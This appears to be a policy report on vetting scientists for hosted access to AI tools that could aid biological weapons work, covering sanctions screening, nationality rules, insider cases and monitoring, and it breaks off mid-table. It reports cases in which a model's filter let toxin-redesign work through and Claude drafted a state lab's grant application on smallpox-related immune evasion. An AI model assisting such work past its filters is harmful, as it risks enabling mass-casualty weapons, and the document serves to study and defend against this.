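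An international host should accept a police certificate from anyone who can get one safely, but not require one. It should promise never to contact an applicant's government without the applicant's consent. If a certificate shows a conviction, the host should ask what the person did. It can then borrow the dual criminality test from extradition law, under which a country will usually hand someone over only if the act is a crime in both countries. This test would generally count a conviction for bombing a building but not one for criticising the president.

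### Sanctions and exclusion lists

Sanctions lists have a practical advantage over police records because governments publish them. Any host can search them without asking the applicant's country for anything.

Feldman and colleagues want hosts to refuse anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons or named on any of three US lists: the Treasury's main sanctions list, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. They argue that fixed lists are more objective than judging whether someone seems trustworthy.

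Sanctions and export-control lists reflect a government's judgement about whom to include, even if they look objective to the host. The US Treasury sanctions people for many reasons, including corruption and drug trafficking. The US Entity List includes institutions, and a junior scientist at one of them may have had nothing to do with the reason it was listed. An international host would do better to start with the United Nations Security Council's list, which has wider backing than any single country's. It would also have to follow the sanctions laws of the country where it operates, which might forbid it to serve someone it would otherwise admit.

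Few people on these lists are biologists, and someone planning a first attack is unlikely to be listed. The search is still worth doing because it is quick and a correct match is serious, but it is hard to tell whether a match is correct.

### An invented example of name matching

Screening software has to allow for different spellings, since names like Mohammed and Zhang can be written many ways in the Latin alphabet, depending on the country and the official recording the name. Software that accepts only exact matches misses people whose names appear in another spelling. Looser matching produces more false matches, especially where many people share a few surnames.

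These numbers are invented because measured error rates for this kind of screening are hard to find. Suppose 5,000 people apply from each of two groups, and one applicant in each group really is on a list. People in Group 1 often share names, and their names have several spellings, so the software wrongly matches 3% of the group's honest applicants. Names in Group 2 are more varied, and the rate is 0.3%.

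The software correctly flags the two listed people, but it also wrongly flags about 150 people in Group 1 and 15 in Group 2, so only two of the 167 flags are right. If the host refused everyone with a match, it would turn away one honest person in 33 from Group 1 and one in 333 from Group 2, although each group contains the same number of listed people.

The host next compares dates of birth. Suppose this rules out 80% of the wrong matches, which leaves 30 in Group 1 and three in Group 2. A reviewer then compares each remaining applicant's birthplace, career, photograph and passport number with the list entry, and clears nine out of ten of those wrongly matched.

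| After this check | Group 1 wrongly flagged | Group 2 wrongly flagged | Listed people still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 150 | 15 | 2 |
| Name and date of birth | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Human review | About 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

At half an hour per name, the reviewer would need about 84 hours to check all 167 names, but 17 or 18 to check the 35 left after the date check. The host can now ask a few people for more evidence instead of refusing 165 honest people.

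Honest people in Group 1 are still ten times as likely to face extra questions, because both later checks remove the same share of errors from each group. In practice the gap could widen, because some list entries give only a year of birth, and officials write 1 January on the papers of some people with no recorded birthday. Other people may also share an applicant's name and full date of birth, which is why an FBI form from 2004 asked for Social Security numbers. Most applicants to an international host would not have that number, so the host would have to use a passport or national identity number, where the list gives one.

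Checking dates of birth could also let a listed person through, if the list had the wrong date or the person had a false passport. The host should therefore treat a difference of a year or two as a possible match and send it to the reviewer. It should also record everyone the reviewer clears, so that someone with a common name doesn't have to prove again at every renewal that they aren't the person on the list.

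### Rules based on nationality or country

Some rules restrict access by country without assessing the individual researcher. NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases since 4 April 2025 (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). The University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025) puts the number of databases at 21, on subjects such as genetic variation, cancer and neurodegenerative disease. NIH also ended ongoing projects.

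NIH's rule depends on where a researcher's institution is, not on the researcher's nationality, so a Chinese scientist at a university in Kenya keeps access, while a Kenyan at a university in Shanghai loses it. The Justice Department rule behind it also covers foreign companies that people or organisations in the six countries own or control (Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025)). This makes it harder to get round the rule by setting up a company elsewhere.

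The bar is still in force. NIH's databases had to meet related security standards in stages, with the last deadline on 25 February 2026. In December, NIH (2025) proposed that other controlled databases holding human data from research it supports should also restrict sharing with the six countries. The consultation closed in March 2026 and NIH (2026) has published the comments, but it doesn't appear to have adopted a final policy.

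NIH's bar on access is meant to keep Americans' health and genetic information from foreign adversaries, not to prevent someone from designing a pathogen. It is still relevant to a secure environment because it covers AnVIL, a platform where researchers analyse genetic data in the cloud. Keeping the data on the host's computers did not exempt users in the six countries.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, uses a broader test. It directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it also told them to end funding for other life-science research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries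 whose oversight does not meet US standards. The government argued in the order that earlier funding could have spread pathogen research to places "without adequate safeguards". NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the order's aims but warned that it threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats.

On 28 July 2026, the government released the policy that carries out the order, about eleven months after the deadline. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy bars certain work with designated countries, institutions and individuals, and requires a risk review of other foreign research. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. How a good laboratory in a weakly regulated country fares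 will depend on how agencies carry out that review. If they look mainly at national laws, they will repeat the mistake of judging B's laboratory by its country's score.

These rules cover funding and don't forbid anyone to use an AI tool. But they might affect which foreign partners a host could support if it relied on US government money.

The case for country rules is strongest when the threat is a government. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning them, and it hid much of the work in institutes that looked civilian. No check on an individual scientist there would have uncovered this, since the employer, the police and the ministry all answered to the same state. A government can also force an honest scientist to hand over results. Country rules also take little work to apply, and applicants know in advance whether they qualify.

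But such a rule refuses nearly everyone it covers for something they haven't done. Scientists in the excluded countries lose tools they could use against outbreaks, and their colleagues elsewhere lose the results. In Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects*, experts in genetics and cancer research said the NIH bar would harm important joint projects. A determined government could also get around the rule by recruiting someone with a different passport or building its own tool. A rule based on citizenship would also exclude a dissident who had fled the government the host was worried about.

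On balance, barring applicants because of their nationality seems hard to justify, and nationality alone should lead to no more than extra questions. It would be better to consider who controls the applicant's institution and who could demand the results. For the most dangerous tools, a host could reasonably refuse an institution if the host has good evidence that the state controlling it is running a weapons programme.

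### Export controls

Export controls restrict what people may send from one country to another, including software and technical knowledge. Canada uses its Export Control List partly to meet its commitments under the treaty banning biological weapons, according to the Government of Canada (2023). Universities have to apply such rules too. Northeastern University London's *Export Control Guidance* (2025) gives staff a list of questions, starting with whether the technology came from the United States. US rules can still apply after a technology has left the country, so a host in Switzerland might need US permission to offer an American model to users in a third country.

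These export controls are in force, but it is unclear how they apply to a secure environment. The host could argue that it exports nothing because the user never receives the model weights. However, the model's answers might count as controlled technical knowledge, and the British government has published separate guidance on remote access and cloud computing. The host would need legal advice on each high-risk tool before opening applications. Feldman and colleagues suggest that governments could also use export controls to keep the most capable models available only through hosted access.

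An export licence usually depends on the technology, its destination and its intended use. If officials refuse one because the tool is too sensitive for a particular country, that is not evidence about the applicant's honesty. The host should record the refusal as a legal obstacle so that it doesn't count against the applicant elsewhere.

### When no record search is possible

For some applicants, the sanctions search will be the only record check the host can make, so the host will have to rely on what the applicant declares and what other people know about their conduct.

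A signed declaration should cover every country where the applicant has lived in the past five years, any convictions or pending charges, and any earlier refusal of clearance, with the reason. It should also state who pays for the work and who will receive the results. Applicants can lie, but a specific lie is easier to disprove than a vague one and gives the host clear grounds to end access. Canada treats false information as a separate factor in clearance decisions. The host should still distinguish a lie from missing information that nobody can supply, which the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) does not do.

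Referees can say whether the applicant has made threats, broken safety rules or left a job after a dispute about misconduct. The most useful referee is someone who worked with the applicant during a period that records don't cover. A referee from the home country may be afraid to speak freely, or may report the call to the authorities, so an exile should be able to name someone else. ATAS allows a different referee if the applicant lives outside their home country.

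In an interview, staff can go through the declaration year by year and ask about anything that doesn't fit. An unexplained gap might be due to unemployment, illness, caring for a parent or time in prison for a protest. The minimum gap that prompts a question should be the same for everyone. Otherwise, people from unfamiliar countries will face more suspicion for the same history.

A sponsor can partly make up for an incomplete background check. The host might suspend the sponsor's access if the sponsor ignored clear warnings, but should not punish it for a deception it couldn't have discovered. Otherwise, few institutions would sponsor anyone whose past they couldn't fully document. Losing access is a more realistic threat than a claim for damages, because suing a sponsor in another country would be slow and expensive.

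The United States has extensive databases, but it also requires laboratories to assess whether staff with access to select agents are suitable. Both the United States and Canada allow people without clearance into restricted areas under escort. Canada requires each escort to accompany only one visitor and stay in the same room, and it excludes anyone whose clearance officials have refused or revoked. An AI host could similarly start an applicant with an undocumented past on closely supervised work.

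Suppose B's name matches an entry on a sanctions list. The reviewer finds that the listed man is 20 years older and from another country, and clears B of the match in half an hour. A police certificate would add little because the state that would issue it also employs B, so the host asks B for a five-year history and speaks to a scientist from outside the government who worked with B during that time.

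The host also checks the directors and main investors of C's company against the lists, because C's own clean record doesn't show who owns the business. C spent two of the past five years studying in another country and can easily get a police certificate from there. C's home country doesn't issue certificates, so for the other three years the host relies on a former employer and the university, and asks C about the months between the two.

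## What a wrongly admitted user could do and what limits it

A host that vets carefully will still sometimes admit the wrong person, because a clean record and a real job are weak evidence of what someone will do next. In a secure environment, that person couldn't copy the model, but they could still use it to plan dangerous work faster and leave with what they had learned.

### Insiders with good credentials

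In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. They eventually traced the spores to a flask that Bruce Ivins kept at the US Army's infectious disease research institute, and concluded that he alone had posted the letters. Ivins died in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the origin of the spores could not be established from the scientific evidence alone.

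If the FBI's conclusion is right, the attacker had almost every credential a host could ask for. Ivins had worked at the institute since 1980. According to CBS News, a panel of mostly psychiatrists reviewed his records after his death and found a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance if officials had known about it. His disclosure forms named someone who held relevant records, but the background investigators never interviewed her or read the records.

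It would be a mistake for a host to ask applicants about their mental health, since most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone, and a foreign host could rarely get the records. The panel did not try to describe a typical bioterrorist, and none of its members believes such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A commentary in The Hospitalist criticised the panel, noting that most of its behavioural analysts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists and warning that people who do such work for law enforcement risk bias.

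A host can learn more from the timing of the checks. The FBI had asked Ivins for a sample from the flask as early as 2002, and by April 2004 it had found that the samples he supplied came from somewhere else, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?*. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004 and did not require a periodic reinvestigation until 2009, CBS News reports. He kept his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007. The FBI may have had good reasons to keep a live investigation quiet, but a host abroad would be even less likely than the Army to hear about one.

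Organised groups have also used trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, recruited science graduates, including a man who had studied virology at Kyoto University. Its attempts to use biological agents failed, but in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin. The Soviet weapons programme hid its purpose from many of its scientists. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), thousands of researchers worked for the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, and most thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A former deputy head of the programme said that some scientists learned its real purpose only when managers promoted them into an inner circle. Many of these scientists could therefore have answered a host's interview questions honestly without revealing that purpose.

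Checking affiliation can still be useful despite these cases. Laboratories may have turned away dangerous people who had no credentials without anyone hearing about it. A confirmed job makes it more likely that the applicant has a real use for the tool, and it lets someone find them afterwards. But it is weak evidence of good intentions, and people with such jobs are also the best able to act on a dangerous answer. Once a host has confirmed who applicants A, B and C are and what they do, nothing in these cases suggests that A is safer because A's employer is better known.

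### The researchers Anthropic blocked

The most recent evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, which in September 2026 described five cases from its own investigations in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It said that they were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because naming them could put them in danger.

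| Research | What the researchers presented | What Anthropic reports | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | A project that appeared to involve civilian researchers | The work was to take place at a military research institute | The company's filter blocked the application requests, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
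| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A study in a credible institution | The plan was at an early stage, and the group probably had the virus | Mostly clerical help with data and study design, from older models |
| Grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Research focused on weakening the virus | The applicant was a state-associated laboratory that described high-containment facilities | A current model drafted the whole application in about an hour |
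| Collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them | New painkillers and other medicines | The programme had state support, and some molecules derived from toxins under export control | The filter let most of the work through |
| Redesign of toxins | Mainly medical uses | The work belonged to a national programme, and its progress reports were deliberately vague about some of the proteins | The filter let most of the work through |

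Anthropic did not establish what the research was for. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times about the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the report before its release, was less cautious, describing the people involved as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Kanchwala's headline, *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, also goes further than the published evidence.

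The company closed the accounts in the last two cases because the users were in places where it does not offer its service, which is a much less serious charge than misuse. Anthropic treats hidden identities as a warning sign, but a scientist in an excluded country who only wants help with a vaccine can't get access openly either. Secrecy would be stronger evidence against someone who could have applied under their own name to an international host.

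Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning those institutions would therefore have stopped much more harmless work than worrying work.

The company chose the five accounts because they were unusual, and nobody outside it can check them in detail. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases still help in judging entry checks. Most of these scientists could probably have proved their identity and job, and several had purposes a sensible reviewer might approve. A host would have learned more by asking where the experiments would take place and who controlled the institution.

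### How much the tools help someone with training

Anthropic says tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous research. It says it can't give the same assurance about its current models. When it released one of them, Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It did this as a precaution, not in response to a measured effect.

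Leading models now do much better than experts on written virology tests, but results so far are mixed on whether they can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. A good test would give trained scientists the same laboratory task with and without the models, but published trials of this kind are hard to find.

The bird flu case is one of the few real examples. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave the researcher limited help, and less than a newer model would have. In the smallpox-related case, a newer model did work in about an hour that would normally take a scientist days or weeks, but the work was writing a grant application. For someone who already has the skills, a general chatbot seems to mainly save time.

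Specialised biological AI tools could make a bigger difference, because they can suggest designs that the scientist would not have thought of. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, considers general AI systems that operate such tools for a user. The combination may have abilities that tests of each part alone would miss, and it could make misuse easier and faster. The brief presents these concerns as preliminary and does not measure them. A host could act on them now by testing its biological tool together with any AI agent that it lets users connect.

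Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological agents shows that trained people with money can still fail at the practical work. The evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of how much AI would help a trained user, so a host has to plan for the possibility that the help might be substantial.

### Limits that can replace some checks at entry

Keeping the weights is the most important limit, because the host can then end the user's access to the model. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model from the code and the training data, so the host also has to withhold any training data that aren't already public. If it withholds both, it can reasonably accept somewhat weaker evidence from an applicant than a developer would need before handing over the full model. But the host can't take back results the user has already seen.

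Least privilege means giving each user only the functions and data that their approved project needs. Applicant B wants to rank mutations that already exist in patients, so B doesn't need a function that designs new viral proteins. If B turned out to be dishonest, the damage would be limited to what B could do with the ranking. The host could therefore approve B on less evidence than it would need for the full tool, and add functions as the project develops.

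This limit has a drawback, because scientists often don't know at the start what they will need. A virologist who has to apply again for each analysis may give up, particularly if the reviewer works in a distant time zone. The host could group functions by hazard and let users move freely within a group. It would also need to give A the same starting permissions as B for the same project, or least privilege would give poorer institutions a worse tool.

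For the riskiest work, the host can require a second person to agree before the tool runs a request or before a result leaves the environment. The second person should work outside the user's chain of command, since a junior colleague may feel unable to refuse, and a government could instruct everyone in its own laboratory. A tiny company like C's may have nobody suitable. The host could provide a reviewer from its own staff or from the shared committee that would also review B's project.

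Requiring a second person to approve requests makes the host less reliant on one applicant's character. This doesn't help much if the reviewer lacks the expertise to understand the request, and it can become a formality if one person has to approve 50 requests a day. The host should therefore reserve it for a small number of functions.

Approvals that expire also make the first decision less important, because the host can review the evidence again. The Ivins case shows why even people with long careers should be reviewed again. An expiry date doesn't stop someone from misusing the tool in the first week, so it can justify accepting slightly outdated evidence but not skipping the checks on a high-risk project.

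### Limits that depend on the checks at entry

Logs can discourage people who have a career to lose, and they help investigators afterwards. The Justice Department used records of Ivins's late hours in the laboratory in its case against him, but those hours had not led anyone to stop him in 2001. Good logs are also a reason to check identity more carefully. Feldman and colleagues argue that monitoring can't show who was responsible unless the host has verified its users, and that verification can't detect gradual misuse without monitoring.

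A host can also use software to flag outputs that resemble a known pathogen or have other worrying features, and a person can review them before the user receives them. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a vaccine researcher produces sequences that look like influenza proteins. The software flags them, and the reviewer releases them after checking the researcher's stated purpose. The same sequences would be much more worrying from someone whose stated purpose was to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy.

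The reviewer in that example can tell the two users apart only because each has described a project. Nearly any request would fit a description as broad as "virus research", so reviewing outputs makes a specific project description more important at entry. Output review also can't identify every danger. Anthropic found that its filter let through most of the venom and toxin work because the same molecules could become medicines.

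Honest pathogen researchers will get far more flags than other users. B might get several a week because B's whole project concerns a dangerous virus. The host should judge its review team partly by how long these users wait, and should not count cleared flags against them. Otherwise, B's record would look worse every month because B was doing the approved work.

Feldman and colleagues also suggest looking for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged outputs or use that doesn't match the stated purpose. A person reviews these signs once enough have built up. This could catch someone who spreads a dangerous project over many small requests. But the host has to know what normal work looks like in the user's field, and its idea of normal may come mainly from large American and European laboratories. Software trained on university researchers who use the tool every day might flag a public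 health virologist who logs in only during outbreaks.

These monitoring methods give the host a chance of noticing that an applicant is dishonest, though none can confirm honesty. The chance of noticing is much better if the host knows who the user is, who employs them and what they plan to do.

### Suspending a person

The host needs a quick response that does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. It could automatically hold back a flagged result and leave the rest of the user's access in place. If a reviewer finds a serious mismatch, the host could suspend the account for a fixed period, tell the user about the problem and ask for an explanation. It should end access permanently only after a second reviewer has considered the evidence and the user's reply. Feldman and colleagues also want a person to review the case before any suspension.

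The early stages of an investigation should be confidential. Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Ivins's institute, became widely known as a person of interest in the anthrax case in August 2002. Investigators had reasons to look at him, such as his earlier access to the same strain, but later established that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. By then the public had associated him with the attacks for years. A host that announced its suspicions, or told an applicant's government about them, could do similar damage on much weaker evidence.

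Suspension is less effective if the same person can return. Anthropic says that the operator of the service in the chikungunya case was back within days of the ban. A host that has verified each user's identity is better placed to recognise someone who reapplies. Suspension can't undo any help the person has already received, so the host may need to warn the employer or the authorities if there is good evidence of danger. In a country where the government may be involved, the host would need to consider carefully whom to tell.

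### Penalties on a whole institution

Feldman and colleagues would let hosts cut off an entire institution. Cutting off an institution would punish honest researchers for something a colleague did, and how badly they suffer would depend on where they work.

Suppose one country has 40 research institutions with 50 users each, and another has a single national laboratory with 50 users. If the host suspends one institution in the first country, it cuts off 50 of 2,000 users, and some of them could continue with a collaborator at another university. Suspending the laboratory in the second country cuts off everyone. That laboratory probably also monitors outbreaks, so a penalty meant for one employee could leave the whole country without the tool when a new virus appears.

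It makes more sense for the host to judge an institution as it would judge a sponsor, by what the institution knew and did, than to suspend it at a fixed threshold of misuse. If the threshold were two cases, a university with 1,000 users could lose access because 0.2% of them misbehaved. If it were a percentage, a laboratory with 20 users would reach 5% after one case. An institution that concealed misuse deserves a penalty even after a single incident, but one that reported it promptly usually doesn't. Punishing institutions that report misuse would also teach others to keep quiet.

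The penalty can be narrower than a full ban. The host could stop accepting the institution's word about new applicants, vet the institution's existing users directly, and require an outside reviewer for sensitive requests until the institution has fixed the problem. If the country has no other suitable laboratory, the host could let outbreak work continue under its own staff's supervision. These arrangements require more from the host than closing an account, but a full ban could leave a country's only virologists without access because of one colleague.

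A full ban is still right when the host has strong evidence that an institution's managers or its government organised the misuse, because the institution then can't be trusted to supervise anyone. This holds however many other laboratories the country has.

### Shared exclusion lists

Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share exclusion lists. If a country's only laboratory were on a shared list, the country could lose access to every restricted tool at once. Each host should therefore read the evidence and make its own decision about a listed institution.

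Each entry should also state what kind of breach took place. Otherwise a second host might refuse a user whose only confirmed offence was logging in from an excluded country, treating them like someone who tried to design a weapon. Hosts should share only confirmed findings, not open suspicions. Entries should expire unless the misuse was deliberate and serious. If the first host withdraws an entry, every other host should get the correction.

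Suppose a colleague of B's uses the environment to ask for designs unrelated to their approved project. The host holds back the results, speaks to the colleague and ends their access. It finds that the laboratory's director had ignored an earlier warning, so it stops accepting the director's endorsements for six months and asks an outside scientist to confirm the work of the remaining users. B loses a few days of work, then continues. The shared list records the colleague's name and the reason, but not the laboratory.

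## Deciding on an application when the evidence is uneven

After the checks, a reviewer usually has firm answers to some of the four vetting questions, weak answers to others and a few gaps. If the host has no agreed way to turn these into a decision, two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same file, and applicants with unfamiliar papers would probably be disadvantaged most.

### Setting the standard before anyone applies

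The host first decides how confident it must be in an applicant before granting access to each tool. The four risk levels in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework are a starting point. Carter and Butchello also include a list, adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, of ways someone could misuse eight types of tool. For example, a tool that predicts a pathogen's properties could help someone find out what makes it more virulent. The host should check each function against the list separately, since one tool may combine harmless and dangerous functions.

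The host can set its standard as the number of independent sources that must support each answer. Two sources are independent if no single dishonest person or employer could have produced both. A percentage wouldn't be a sensible standard, because nobody has the data to say that an applicant is 99% likely to be honest. The table shows one possible standard.

| Question | Medium-risk tool | High-risk tool | Evidence that could count |
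|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person who they say they are? | An official document matched to a live person | The same | Passport, identity card, or a video call with another official document and the employer's confirmation |
| Do they belong to a real scientific organisation? | One source the applicant doesn't control | Two independent sources | University login, call to a published number, funder, customer |
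| Is the purpose legitimate? | An explanation that fits their background | A specific project that someone outside the team has reviewed for misuse | Grant, director's account, interview, committee review |
| Is there a known reason to refuse? | Sanctions search and signed declaration | These, plus evidence covering the past five years | Police certificate, or a referee who knew the applicant at the time |

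The host should publish this table and apply it to everyone. US identity rules already include something similar. Guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, require organisations that check identities to state which evidence they accept, justify its strength at each level, and explain how they help applicants who lack it. The latest revision also requires some way of handling exceptions, such as a trained "trusted referee" who deals with unusual cases or an "applicant reference" who vouches for part of the applicant's identity. The guidelines cover only identity, so a host would have to work out its own rules for the other three questions.

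### When a document is missing

A reviewer who finds a document missing should ask why. If the applicant's country doesn't issue it, or getting it would be dangerous or very expensive, the reviewer offers the substitutes on the published list. If the applicant could easily get the document but left it out, the reviewer asks for it again. The host should record which documents each country issues, so that the next applicant from there doesn't have to prove that a document is unavailable.

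Britain accepts substitutes for some missing criminal record checks when it licenses security guards. Applicants who have lived abroad for six months or more in the past five years need a check from that country. If no official source can supply one, they can instead provide a sworn oath and a character reference from a qualified professional who knew them at the time, according to the Security Industry Authority's reply to an information request (SIA, 2025).

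The authority can't count refugees separately, so it gave figures for people with "discretionary leave", a category that includes many refugees. Their applications took an average of 19.81 working days, against 10.26 for everyone else. Over five years it approved 26,555 and refused 163, or about 0.6%, though the refusal figure may leave out applications it withdrew because evidence didn't arrive. This shows that a regulator can process thousands of applicants who have incomplete records, with a delay of about two extra weeks each, but not that an oath stops applicants from lying.

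Some research databases drop a requirement that doesn't exist in the applicant's country. The International Cancer Genome Consortium asked for an ethics approval letter only from people whose country or region required one, and it largely trusted applicants to describe their own obligations. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012) reports that by June 2012 the consortium had approved 123 users on 19 projects and rejected nobody. Only one of the 19 projects had needed local ethics approval.

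A platform for sharing clinical trial data received 172 proposals between 2014 and 2017, and 111 of the applicants said their project didn't need ethics approval. The platform approved 81% of those proposals, with or without conditions, and 85% of the rest, according to figures in *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data*. Not having an ethics approval letter therefore made little difference to the outcome.

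These databases mainly protected patients' privacy, so an organization that hosts dangerous tools shouldn't copy them completely. If the host waived the biosafety committee's letter for applicant B, nobody outside B's team would have considered how the project could go wrong. A substitute for the letter would give the host evidence about those risks from someone outside the team.

### Provisional and narrower access

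The reviewer marks each of the four answers as met, unclear or failed. If all four meet the standard, the host approves the project. If an answer fails, for instance because the applicant lied about a job, the host refuses. If an answer is unclear, the reviewer asks for one more specific piece of evidence and sets a deadline for it.

While it waits for missing evidence, the host could offer access to fewer functions, or provisional access that ends on a fixed date unless the evidence arrives. For example, it could let the applicant run a high-risk tool for 90 days on viruses for which the results are already published. The applicant would learn whether the tool is useful while gaining little dangerous knowledge.

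According to FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, banks in Singapore similarly offer limited-purpose accounts to higher-risk customers, such as people convicted of serious financial crime. These customers can meet basic banking needs while the bank monitors them more closely. Banks must document their risk assessments and have a clear way to review rejections.

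Provisional access has two problems. First, a patient attacker can behave well for 90 days, so the host should still require the missing evidence before granting full access. Second, the host may never make a final decision, leaving scientists from poorer countries with a permanently worse tool. The host should therefore set itself a deadline, and publish how many people from each country have provisional access and how long they have had it.

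An applicant whose identity is still uncertain should not get even provisional access to a high-risk tool, because the host couldn't find them afterwards or recognise them if they applied again.

### Recording the reasons

For each decision, the reviewer writes down which answers met the standard, what evidence supported them and what was missing. A refused applicant should get the same information, except where it would identify a confidential referee. An applicant who is told "We could not confirm your employer from a second source" knows what to fix.

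The China Kadoorie Biobank, a large health study of Chinese adults, sends every rejected data request to an independent committee. The biobank says applicants receive a summary of the reasons, which may include advice on resubmitting. The British security regulator writes to applicants before a refusal takes effect and gives them 21 days to respond. A host could do the same, since the applicant may be able to clear up a misunderstanding in one email.

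Written reasons also make reviewers easier to compare. GA4GH has set up a working group on consistent review criteria for genetic data, partly because committees differ in how they handle requests. A host could test its consistency by giving the same file to two reviewers and comparing their decisions. It could also swap the country named in a file and see whether the decision changes.

### Measured delays and refusals

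The committees that control access to genetic data are a close comparison, but it is hard to find out how often they refuse applicants from particular countries. NIH organises its figures by committee, judging by the title of its *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*.

There is more evidence on delays. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 committee members. Just over a third said a review took less than a week, and 27% said it took about a month or longer. The common causes of delay they named included incomplete applications (71%), checks on the researcher's identity and credentials (34%), and checks on whether the institution was trustworthy (23%). Applicants B and C would be especially likely to face the last two. But 24 of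 the 35 worked on committees in North America or Europe, and the survey didn't compare applicants from different countries.

Researchers report longer waits than committees do. A straightforward application for cancer genome data takes two to three months on average, according to *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, which draws on the experience of a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. In an older survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 30 of 80 people who had used NIH's dbGaP database got their data in under three months, and another 30 waited three to four months. Researchers probably report longer waits partly because they count the time their own university's lawyers take. A host should measure the whole time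 from the first form to the first login.

Britain's ATAS scheme for vetting foreign researchers has better figures on processing time. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that the scheme had received about 35,000 applications in 2025 and that officials finished about 98% within 30 working days. They had completed one urgent case in about 14 days, so the scheme can move quickly without a formal fast track. The other 2% would be about 700 applications a year. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, described delays of up to six months and said that companies had left university projects because of the wait, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). A host should therefore publish how long its slowest cases take as well as the average.

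The government has been less open about ATAS refusals. In 2011, Britain's information regulator upheld the government's decision to withhold a breakdown of them on national security grounds (ICO, *Foreign and Commonwealth Office*, 2011).

Visa refusal rates are published, although visa officers judge other things, such as whether a student can pay the fees and will go home afterwards. The United States refused 35% of student visa applications in 2025. The rate was 9% for Europeans, 41% for Asians and 64% for Africans, according to ICEF Monitor (2026). Shorelight's *Beyond the Interview* (2026) reports rates of 70% or more in many countries of the Global South. Shorelight recruits foreign students for American universities, so it benefits when more of them get visas, but its figures come from the State Department. The refusal rates don't show how many of the refused students were genuine.

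Refusal rates can also depend on who makes the decision. In 2025, 15.8% of Indian applications for Schengen visas were unsuccessful, but the rate for applications to Slovenia was 46.1% (Business Today, 2026). Slovenia may attract weaker applications, which would explain some of the difference. Officials applying the same rules may also judge similar people differently.

### An invented comparison of three rules

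This example uses invented numbers because no host has published real ones. Suppose 10,000 genuine researchers and ten people who intend harm apply for a tool. Group 1, from countries where the listed documents are common, has 6,000 genuine applicants and five who intend harm. Group 2, from countries where the documents are rare, has 4,000 genuine applicants and five who intend harm.

Under the same-documents rule, 95% of genuine applicants pass in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. This gap is wide, but not much wider than the one between European and African applicants for American student visas. Applicants who intend harm also pass if they have the right papers, as 30% do in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2.

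The host then refuses 300 genuine applicants in Group 1 and 2,400 in Group 2, or 2,700 in all. On average, it admits 1.5 harmful applicants from Group 1 and 0.5 from Group 2, or 2 in total, though the actual total could easily be one or four.

If the host accepts substitutes, Group 1 is unaffected. In Group 2, 80% of genuine applicants pass, and so do 30% of those who intend harm, because some substitutes are easier to fake. The host refuses 1,100 genuine applicants and expects to admit 3.0 harmful ones.

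The host could also exclude Group 2 altogether. For instance, UK Biobank (2024), a store of health data from 500,000 people, said it couldn't accept applications from researchers based in countries on the British and American sanctions lists. If the host in the example excluded Group 2, it would refuse 4,300 genuine people and admit 1.5 harmful ones.

| Rule | Genuine people refused | Harmful people admitted | Harmful users left if controls stop a third |
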